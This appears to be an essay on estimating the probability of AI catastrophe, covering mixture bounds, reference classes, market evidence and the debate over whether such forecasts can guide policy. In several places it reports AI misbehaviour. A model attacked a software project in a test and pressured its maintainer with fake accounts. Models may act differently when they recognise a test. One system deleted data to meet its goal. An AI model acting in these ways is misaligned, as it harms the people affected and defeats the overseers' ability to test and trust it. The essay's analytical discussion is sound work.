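A simple calculation supports the fourth premise. Suppose someone gives credence w to a view on which the risk is p, and the rest of their credence to views on which the risk averages q. Their overall probability is

P = w × p + (1 − w) × q

Because q can't be negative, P must be at least w × p. Anyone who wants to keep the total under 0.1% must give less than 0.5% credence to a view on which the risk is 20%. The table shows how much credence in a worrying view would be enough, on its own, to bring the total up to each limit.

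| Risk on the worrying view | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.1% | Limit of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

The sceptics' median estimate in the 2023 adversarial collaboration was 0.12%. A sceptic with that estimate could give at most 0.6% credence to the concerned group's 20%. Across 200 similar disagreements with well-informed people, that sceptic would have to expect the other side to be right in only about one.

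In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, an earlier post, the same philosopher gives some weight to each of several ways of estimating existential risk. Humanity's survival so far suggests a low figure. The absence of visible alien civilisations might suggest a high one, if most civilisations destroy themselves before they spread through the galaxy. Other approaches are to trust specialists or to judge the arguments directly. The philosopher concludes that anything from about 0.1% to 5% is reasonable for an existential catastrophe from any cause this century, and leans towards 1%, but calls these "basically made-up numbers".

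The bound follows from the rules of probability, so the dispute is about how large w should be. One commenter on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* pointed out that 1.2 billion people believe in Hinduism, including far more scientists than believe human-level AI is imminent, and asked whether its metaphysics therefore deserves more than 1%. Another replied that advanced AI, unlike supernatural claims, doesn't conflict with known physics. This difference is relevant, but it shows only that the worrying view is possible. To justify a particular weight, we need evidence about AI or about the judgment of the people who hold the view.

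### When the argument for a tiny risk is wrong

Some sceptics have arguments for a tiny risk, not just a hunch. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why even a good argument seldom justifies a tiny probability. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

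P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in 1,000. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

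Serious flaws are probably more common than that. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also examine a 1999 analysis of whether a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, but it relied on about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

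The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a flaw in the safety case. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, without accounting for the fact that nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at under one in a trillion per year. Finding a flaw in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence, even though it doesn't show that there is danger.

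Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk sceptical of AI risk, recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos calculated whether it could set fire to the atmosphere. They trusted their reassuring answer because they had a fairly good theory of nuclear reactions. But Ord and colleagues note that a bomb Los Alamos designed for a 1954 test exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, because the designers had overlooked a reaction involving one type of lithium. We have no comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave. If an argument puts the AI risk at one in a million, but has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is wrong, the overall probability is about 0.1%.

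This reasoning tends to raise only very low estimates. Doubt about an argument for a 10% risk can move the estimate in either direction, and doubt about an argument for near-certain catastrophe will lower it. The revised estimate also depends on the risk if the argument fails, which is usually the hardest quantity to estimate. If that risk were also one in a million, a flaw in the argument would make no difference. *Probing the Improbable* therefore gives a good reason not to take tiny estimates at face value, but it can't show how large the risk is.

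### Imagined dangers

Ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability. A lack of good evidence that the risk is below 0.1% doesn't give anyone good evidence that it is above 0.1%.

Careless use of the mixture bound would also inflate the estimated risk of any danger someone can imagine. Suppose we list 200 independent ways the world might end, and give each a 0.5% credence that its risk is 20%. Each contributes at least 0.1%, and together they imply about an 18% chance of disaster. Making the list longer would raise the total even if nobody had learned anything new about the world.

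Ord and colleagues discuss whether their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for it to do so, which means that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the two risks cancel out. AI is different because companies are deliberately trying to build systems that could outcompete people at almost everything, and some AI systems have already behaved deceptively or harmfully in tests. Without this evidence, the argument from ignorance would apply equally well to pencils.

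*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings about the space shuttle *Challenger* before it broke apart in 1986. It argues that a warning needs less support to deserve attention when the possible disaster is larger. It also considers the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that a stranger could then justify any demand by threatening a large enough disaster, however improbable. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But a stranger could claim 10% as easily as one in a billion, so the reply works only if there is independent reason to believe the claims.

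### Failed predictions

People have often predicted the end of the world, and they have always been wrong. Ball (2026) similarly argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

Failed predictions of apocalypse are strong evidence against nearly certain forecasts, but weak evidence against moderate ones. If 20 independent predicted apocalypses had each had a 50% chance of happening, humanity's chance of surviving them all would have been about one in a million. With a 5% chance each, it would have been 36%. The perfect record of failure is also less informative than it looks, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of extinction.

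Missed dates should count against the forecasters who gave them. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) criticises *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Its authors called 2027 their most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. One of them, Scott Alexander, has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. If 2030 passes without such a catastrophe, the scenario's timetable will have been wrong, but that will be much weaker evidence against his overall estimate, which has no deadline. Most forecasters have also underestimated AI progress in recent years.

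### What a low estimate requires

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four main ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals might keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so its probability is the product of the four probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures.

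| Chance that each safeguard works | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 66% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 90% | 0.01% |

Cappelen and colleagues think it is too optimistic to give every safeguard a 90% chance of working. They argue that money and talent are pouring into AI, and that a ban would require countries and companies to stop racing one another. They add that AI systems might compete with people for resources, and that oversight would have to keep working as the systems improved. Someone who sees an 80% chance that either a scientific obstacle or a ban will prevent catastrophe must still be more than 75% confident that at least one of the other two safeguards will work to keep the estimated risk under 5%. Keeping it under 0.1% requires more than 99.5% confidence.

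These figures cover a few thousand years and count a drastic loss of human autonomy as destruction, so they should be higher than estimates of extinction by 2100. As with Carlsmith's chain, the result also depends on the number of steps. Eight safeguards, each with a 50% chance of failing, would give a risk of only 0.4%.

David Thorstad is the best-known philosophical critic of high estimates. In "Exaggerating the Risks", a series of blog posts, he argues that published estimates of existential risk often go far beyond the evidence for them. One of his targets is Carlsmith's report. Thorstad objects that even if AI systems would find some power useful, it does not follow that they would seek enough of it to disempower humanity.

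This is a good objection to an estimate of 20%, but it doesn't by itself justify an extremely low one such as Thorstad's 0.00002%. If there is even a 1% chance that he is badly mistaken and Carlsmith's original 5% is about right, the overall probability is at least 0.05%, or 2,500 times his estimate. He could reply that Carlsmith's figure deserves far less than 1% credence because so little evidence supports it, but he would need great confidence in his own reading of a new and disputed subject.

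Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is another prominent sceptic. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives his estimate as 0%, while Field cites a 2023 post that puts it below 1%. These estimates are very different, because no evidence could raise a probability of exactly zero, while an estimate below 1% could be 0.9%, which is nine times as high as 0.1%. According to a commenter on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, LeCun often suggests that human-level AI is about 20 years away. If so, his low estimate must depend mainly on an expectation that people will keep such systems under control.

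### Humanity's record of survival

Humans have survived for so long that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is probably low. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a constant extinction risk of one in 14,000 a year, a species would last that long only about once in a million times, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would be 10%, so the true rate is probably lower than that too.

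One in 87,000 a year is about 0.11% a century. Counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the probable limit tenfold, to about 0.01% a century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also test whether survivorship bias undermines the result, since only a species that survived could do the calculation. In their simplest model of the bias, the limits at most double, because a species that survived a very high risk would usually have developed science quickly and so would have a short history.

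This limit covers only dangers that have stayed constant or fallen over that period. These include asteroids, supervolcanoes and undiscovered natural hazards, but not nuclear war or AI. People have not lived for even a year alongside AI systems far more capable than they are, so there is no record from which to calculate a limit. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gives four years of survival, which by the 10% standard suggests only that the annual risk was probably below 44%.

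We could instead use other new technologies as the reference class, the set of past cases from which to calculate a base rate. Under Laplace's rule of succession, an event that has never happened in n cases has an estimated 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. If we count 1,000 inventions, none of which killed everyone, the chance that the next one does is about 0.1%. If we count only three inventions that leading scientists feared might end humanity, the chance is 20%. We could also treat advanced AI as a more intelligent competitor rather than an invention. The comparison is then with earlier human species, and *X-Risk Agnosticism* observes that their record against more intelligent rivals isn't encouraging.

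None of these reference classes is clearly the right one. The record of inventions is a reason to start with a low estimate, but most inventions could not make plans or improve themselves. Someone who starts from a base rate of 0.1% still has to judge how much AI's unusual features should change that estimate.

### What interest rates can reveal

Financial markets may offer a different kind of evidence. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect AI to transform the world soon. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, and when people save less, borrowers must offer higher rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because rapid growth could raise them while the prospect of extinction would lower them.

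In a simple version of the standard model, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ measures impatience, δ is the annual risk of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With 1% impatience, no extinction risk, 2% growth and γ equal to 1, the rate is 3%. If people instead expected 30% annual growth, the figure Chow and colleagues use to define successful transformative AI, the rate would be 31%.

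In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. The paper adds evidence, from inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries, that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates.

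Even if markets are efficient, interest rates are much better evidence about rapid growth than about moderate extinction risks. A 10% chance of extinction by 2100, or about 0.14% a year, would raise the interest rate in the example only from 3% to 3.14%. Government borrowing or a change in inflation risk could easily hide an effect of that size. Low rates are therefore evidence against the first premise, that AI will soon exceed human ability, but they can't show that the risk of extinction is negligible.

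Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth mainly brings new products, for example, people might save more to buy them later. People who fear extinction might also keep saving, because they will need the money if they are wrong.

Recent evidence makes the theory harder to apply. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, especially after releases that forecasters took as good news about AI progress. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* gives the conventional reading, that investors lowered their growth expectations, but doubts that it fully explains the fall. Investors might instead buy safe bonds because they fear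 that AI will disrupt their other sources of income. If news of faster AI progress can lower yields, low yields are not good evidence that investors expect little from AI.

### The case for near-certain extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject both low and moderate estimates. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, puts Yudkowsky's estimate above 99%.

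*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a separate introduction that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, first argues that AI progress won't stop at human level. Its example is the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. It then argues that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. Finally, it argues that governments could still prevent the catastrophe with a sufficiently aggressive response.

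The argument depends heavily on the claim about wrong goals. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* summarises the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to have goals at all: companies will want systems that pursue them, and training may produce such systems by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Carlsmith, stress that developers don't choose the goals directly. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food that also leads them to enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. An AI could similarly learn goals that match its developers' wishes in training but have little to do with them afterwards.

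Most moderate estimators accept that AI can exceed human ability and that some systems will pursue goals. They stop agreeing when the argument moves from imperfect goals to lethal ones. In Carlsmith's chain, this is roughly the step to permanent disempowerment, which he put at 40% and superforecasters at 5%. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. A country that seeks power doesn't necessarily wipe out its rivals, and may care at least a little about their people.

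Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system vastly more capable than people could kill them without hating them, and that people would get only one chance to control it. These points make the danger serious, but they don't justify near-certainty. If the case depends on four claims, each would need a probability of about 99.75%, given the ones before it, for all four to have a 99% chance of being true. The mixture bound also limits high estimates. Someone who puts the risk above 99% can give at most about 1.1% credence to a view on which it is only 10%, because any more would bring their overall estimate below 99%.

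The book's title is also a conditional claim. Someone can be sure that superintelligence would kill everyone but see a 20% chance that governments will prevent it from being built, which makes the overall probability about 80%. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has a less extreme view. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives his estimate as about 50%, and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

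### A newcomer's path through the objections

The mathematician Timothy Gowers had long worried more about climate change than about AI. In 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, and later asked Gowers to advise his new institute. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he should be. His October 2026 essay doesn't argue for a particular probability.

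Gowers divides the debate into layers. The first contains the objections that occur to people immediately, the second contains the standard rejoinders, and the third contains replies to those rejoinders. He admits that until recently he relied on first-layer objections. In a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us.

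The usual reply is that a system doesn't need feelings to want something in the sense that matters. A chess program feels no desire to win, but it reliably finds moves that stop its opponent from winning. A system that planned equally well in the real world could be just as hard to stop.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry disputes that AI systems will develop dangerous aims of this kind, and answers the title's question with "nothing much". One argument for his position is that developers select AI systems for usefulness and obedience, much as breeders selected dogs for tameness. A defender of the rejoinder can respond that developers select for behaviour they can observe, and that a capable system might behave well only while people are watching. The disagreement is then about what training produces, which researchers can partly test.

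Reading further moved Gowers towards taking the risk seriously. He read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours and thought it better than he had expected. But knowing the rejoinders should not automatically raise anyone's estimate, since the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration studied them at length and barely changed theirs. Gowers claims only that anyone who dismisses the risk with a first-layer objection should know the standard answer and have a reply to it.

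### Updating on an incident

New evidence should change an estimate according to its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), for example, describes a July 2026 incident in which an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Some of the model's safeguards had been switched off for the test. The institute reported no resulting harm.

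Suppose Maria thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will be very hard to control. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 1% if it isn't, so her overall estimate is 2.9%. She thinks an incident like this had a 60% chance of happening by now if control is very hard, and 30% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so her odds that control is very hard rise from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18%. Her estimate of the risk of catastrophe rises to about 4.5%.

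The likelihood ratio is a matter of judgment. Someone who thought the behaviour was ten times as likely if control is very hard would raise their estimate from 2.9% to 11%, while someone who thought that switching off safeguards would produce such behaviour whether or not control is very hard would barely change theirs. The incident is also better evidence of how a model may behave than of whether any model could defeat humanity, so it should have little effect on sceptics who are confident mainly because they think people would contain a rogue system.

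Reassuring evidence should count in the same way. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute repeated the scenario. If Maria thinks this result is 1.5 times as likely if control is not very hard as if it is, her estimate falls from 4.5% to about 3.5%. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less partly because they recognised the test, and she might reasonably lower her estimate by less.

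She must also consider how many tests researchers run. Suppose each test has a 1% chance of producing such an incident if control is very hard and a 0.2% chance if it isn't. An incident in a single test would have a likelihood ratio of 5. But over 1,000 independent tests, the chance of at least one incident is almost 100% in the first case and 86% in the second, so learning only that at least one had happened would have a ratio of less than 1.2. The number of incidents would be far more informative, because she should expect about ten if control is very hard and two if it isn't.

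## The objection that the numbers are too unreliable to guide policy

Maria's 3.5% follows correctly from her other figures, but those figures are all guesses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't act on such guesses. They claim that nobody has justified any particular figure well enough for a government to restrict people's freedom because of it. They accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to forecasts of AI catastrophe in research or private decisions.

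Narayanan and Kapoor think a government must be able to explain the forecast behind a policy that burdens people who may not share its fears, such as a ban on companies releasing their AI models openly. A horse-racing tipster owes no such explanation, because people can ignore the tip. A forecaster could justify a figure with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good record on similar questions, but they argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

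### Past cases

Insurers use past cases to estimate a driver's risk of an accident. Different choices of data might change the estimate by 20%, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to match with past cases. Tetlock's example is a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015 but resembled failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties and forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction by AI far more unusual. Forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can be used to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

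The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that the parts of the scenario have precedents. AI already outperforms people in many narrow areas. Some systems have pursued the wrong goal, including one trained to sort data quickly that did so by deleting it. Humans, the most capable species so far, have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. Tokson suggests estimating a probability for each part and multiplying them.

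These precedents make the danger credible, but they are compatible with very different probabilities. Misalignment will seem almost certain to someone who counts every AI system that has pursued a wrong goal, and much rarer to someone who counts only those that tried to seize power. The reference classes in the previous section gave starting points from 0.1% to 20%, and past cases don't provide enough evidence for a government to choose among them.

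### Theory

Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any that people have seen hit the Earth. They have observed thousands of small impacts and use these to extrapolate the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear weapons tests to help calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide.

For AI, the main unknowns are technological progress and how people will govern it, and no comparable physical model exists. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this assumption as much shakier than those about asteroids, and the estimate would still not give the probability of losing control. They add that even someone with a good model would have to guess how likely the model was to be wrong.

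A calculation can make guesses look like measurements. In *The Doom Franchise*, Ben Recht (2026) warns that computers give predictions of doom an "illusory objectivity". He compares today's forecasts with *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer simulation in the 1970s to support warnings of overpopulation and environmental collapse. His warning applies to Froolow's simulation, which produced 5,000 results from the opinions of 42 people. But the failure of some earlier forecasts doesn't show whether the estimates of AI risk are too high or too low.

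The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that there is no basis for claiming that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030, because nobody can specify the operations that would produce such a machine. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that by this standard nobody could forecast any invention without already knowing how to make it. In 2022, forecasters didn't know how to build an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they still expected one by 2030 or 2035. Those dates were too late, but much better than having no idea.

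### Track records

Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only ask people to trust her judgment. Judgments differed widely even among participants in the 2022 tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation of the kind anyone might offer. In one scenario, an AI cooled the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally killed everyone.

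A good record on ordinary questions can't show whose figure is right, because it is little evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, their forecasts differ on only one event in 100. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about 100 million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, each would need about a trillion.

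These figures are large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events hides the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, that luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough, including about 1,000 on events with a probability below 1%. That is still many more than anyone could ask about catastrophes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. They think that AI researchers, like safety specialists, tend to choose their field because of what they already believe about AI, and that stating a high p(doom) can signal commitment to AI safety. They argue that forecasters are unusually likely to belong to the effective altruism movement, though this is truer of the tournament's experts than of its superforecasters.

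Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score encourages high answers, because it heavily penalizes a forecaster for calling an event nearly impossible if it then happens. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting 0.505%, the average of the two and about 50 times the lower figure. But 0.505% is also the fair price for a bet, so reporting it isn't an error. They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want restrictions must prove their case. That rule about the burden of proof is defensible, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high.

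### Acting without a number

Governments often regulate risks that they can't measure precisely. Tokson gives climate change, pandemics and genetic modification as examples, though he accepts that AI is more uncertain than any of them. He argues that if governments could not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject, a huge number of existing laws would be illegitimate. He favours a "maximin" strategy for AI, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

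Tokson relies heavily on the claim that most AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or an equivalent outcome. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, a majority gave that answer to only one of the three wordings of the question, and that majority was 51%. Maximin is also hard to apply when every option could end in catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If that is even possible, the worst case with regulation may be as bad as without it.

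A reader's comment below Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make matters worse. They could know whether a policy helps or harms without knowing the size of the risk, just as we can know that seat belts save lives without knowing how many crashes there will be, but they would need evidence of the policy's effect. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asks whether those policies should also have to help if the risk is high.

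A decision can depend on a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a $1 billion rule would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. Someone who rejects the rule only because it costs too much must believe the probability of the catastrophe is below 0.1%. But someone who rejects it as an illegitimate use of power reveals nothing about the probability, so this reply answers only part of the objection.

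Words can also imply numbers. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic, Narayanan and Kapoor responded that this was about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. That puts their standard for optimism near 0.015%, though this isn't an estimate of the risk. A reader still learns more about their view from that figure than from the word "negligible", which one person might use for 1% and another for one in a million.

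### How the argument changed in 2025 and 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They still think that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, and they add that the effects of policies are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction". They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They hope that people who disagree about the risk can still agree on early-warning systems, whistleblower protections and more research.

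They also explain why limiting powerful AI to a few developers might be dangerous. If many products relied on the same model, one flaw could affect all of them, and only a few companies' researchers would have the access needed to study the model's safety. This partly answers the reader who asked for evidence, though it explains how restrictions could backfire without measuring how often they would.

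One of their recommendations doesn't meet their own standard of robustness, that a policy should do no harm if its assumptions are wrong. They would cautiously promote competition, including through openly released models, while accepting that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. If p is the probability that it leads to such a loss of control, the policy is worth its risk only when

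p × loss < (1 − p) × gain

If the loss from a catastrophe would be 1,000 times the gain from avoiding restrictions, the probability of catastrophe, p, must be below about 0.1% for the expected gain to exceed the expected loss. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare to change course if AI develops differently from how the two expect, which would reduce the loss if the warning came early enough. Narayanan and Kapoor still have to judge whether p is low enough, even if they never write down a figure. In slides based on the same work, Narayanan judges society's readiness for catastrophic risks without giving a number: "We have work to do but we're on track."

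The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that anyone can set "speculative" risks apart and give them low priority. The word "speculative" describes the quality of the evidence for a risk. To decide that the risk deserves little money or attention, a government also needs some view of how likely and how serious it is.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more open to some restrictions in a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They write that precaution is sometimes warranted but needs a stronger justification than a response to demonstrated harm does. The justification should be stronger still if a rule burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm or bypasses normal lawmaking. They concede that limiting access to advanced AI might help against cyberattacks in the short run, but expect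 freely available models to catch up within months. The essay is mainly about people misusing AI, and they don't withdraw their objection to extinction probabilities in it.

### Which policy the forecast assumes

Another reader of the 2024 essay objected that the meaning of a forecast depends on whether it assumes people will act to prevent the catastrophe. We can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it, and then judge whether a deflection programme is worthwhile. If we were instead certain that people would deflect every dangerous asteroid, the forecast would be close to zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude that we could cancel the programme.

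AI has no such simple baseline, because without human action there would be no AI. It is also unrealistic to assume that people will improve AI but do nothing to make it safe, since companies want products that do what customers ask. The reader concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe are entirely useless for policy.

This objection goes too far, because a government choosing between two policies needs the probability of catastrophe under each one, not a baseline without human action. Yudkowsky, who is far more worried than Narayanan and Kapoor, also objects to p(doom) partly for this reason. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he asks for "action-conditional doom", meaning the probability of doom given what people do. A forecaster who puts the overall risk at 10% might think a proposed law would lower it to 5% or make no difference, and a government can't learn which from the 10%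 alone.

### What the number is for

Harford questions what forecasts of doom are meant to achieve, and doubts that exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI. Some forecasts help people make decisions, especially where data are plentiful, as with traffic or the weather. But people often make predictions to start a conversation, attract attention or improve their reputations. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, succeeded largely by advertising the predictions that came true. Shendruk also objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific, which gives authority to a claim that has no data behind it.

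*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that asking for the number can be a useful way to start a conversation, for example with someone who works at a leading AI company. If they answer below 1%, it makes sense to discuss the arguments for the danger, and if they answer 80%, to discuss what they should do about it. In its view, the number is much less useful between people who already know the arguments. Yudkowsky adds that two people can give the same figure for completely different reasons.

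Even an accurate number can leave out what a decision-maker most needs to know. Harford retells a story about strategists at a large maker of mainframe computers who had carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They had not thought seriously about whether mainframes or smaller machines, such as laptops and games consoles, would supply it. He suggests they should have hired a science-fiction writer.

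*Dark Speculation* (2025) makes a related case for imagining possible disasters systematically. With advanced AI, we can't list all the possible events, whereas with ordinary uncertainty we lack only their probabilities. An incomplete list is a serious problem for anyone who adds up the probabilities of separate routes to catastrophe. It matters less for a broad question, such as whether AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity, which has a clear meaning even if nobody has imagined how it would happen.

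Governments already plan with scenarios. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set that the office created in 2023 to help policymakers prepare for different ways AI might develop. Scenarios can show that a plan works in one future and fails in another. But a government with four scenarios still has to divide its budget among them, which requires at least a rough idea of how likely each one is. Scenarios can therefore usefully supplement probabilities, but can't entirely replace them.

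### Using a range

A forecaster who can't justify a single figure can give a range or set of probabilities, called an imprecise probability. Analysts call it deep uncertainty when people can't agree on the probabilities or on how their choices would affect the outcome. In those situations, analysts look for policies that do well across the whole range of probabilities, rather than the policy that is best at one of them.

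In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. We have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides are like the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

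Two experts can give the same probability of catastrophe with very different amounts of ignorance. Lohn divides an expert's confidence into certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 100%. The probability is C / (C + N). An expert with C at 25% and N at 75% gives catastrophe a probability of 25%. So does an expert with C at 0.1%, N at 0.3% and I at 99.6%, but the second expert's range from Belief (C) to Plausibility (C + I) is 0.1% to 99.7%. Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

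A much narrower range can settle some decisions. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is somewhere between 0.1% and 20%, and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A government is considering a testing programme that would reduce the probability by a tenth and a pause in AI development that would halve it.

| Policy | Cost | Expected benefit at 0.1% | Expected benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
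| Testing programme | $2 billion | $10 billion | $2 trillion |
| Pause | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $10 trillion |

The testing programme is worth its cost at every probability in the range, so people who disagree about the risk can agree to pay for it. The pause breaks even at 2%. It would waste a huge amount of money at 0.1% and be an excellent investment at 20%, so the range alone isn't enough to decide whether to choose it.

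### What a range gives up

The government still has to decide about the pause. If it waits until everyone agrees, AI development continues, just as it would if the pause were rejected. If it applies maximin to the range, it will judge both options as if the probability of catastrophe were 20%, and choose the pause. Whoever argued for the highest credible figure would then decide the policy. If the government picked a best estimate within the range, it could make a decision, but it would again be relying on a single uncertain number.

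Choosing the ends of the range also takes judgment. If the lower end were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the testing programme's smallest expected benefit would be $1 billion, less than its cost, and the range would no longer settle that choice either. Lohn's range of 0.1% to 99.7% would settle the decision about the testing programme in this example but leave open almost any decision about an expensive policy.

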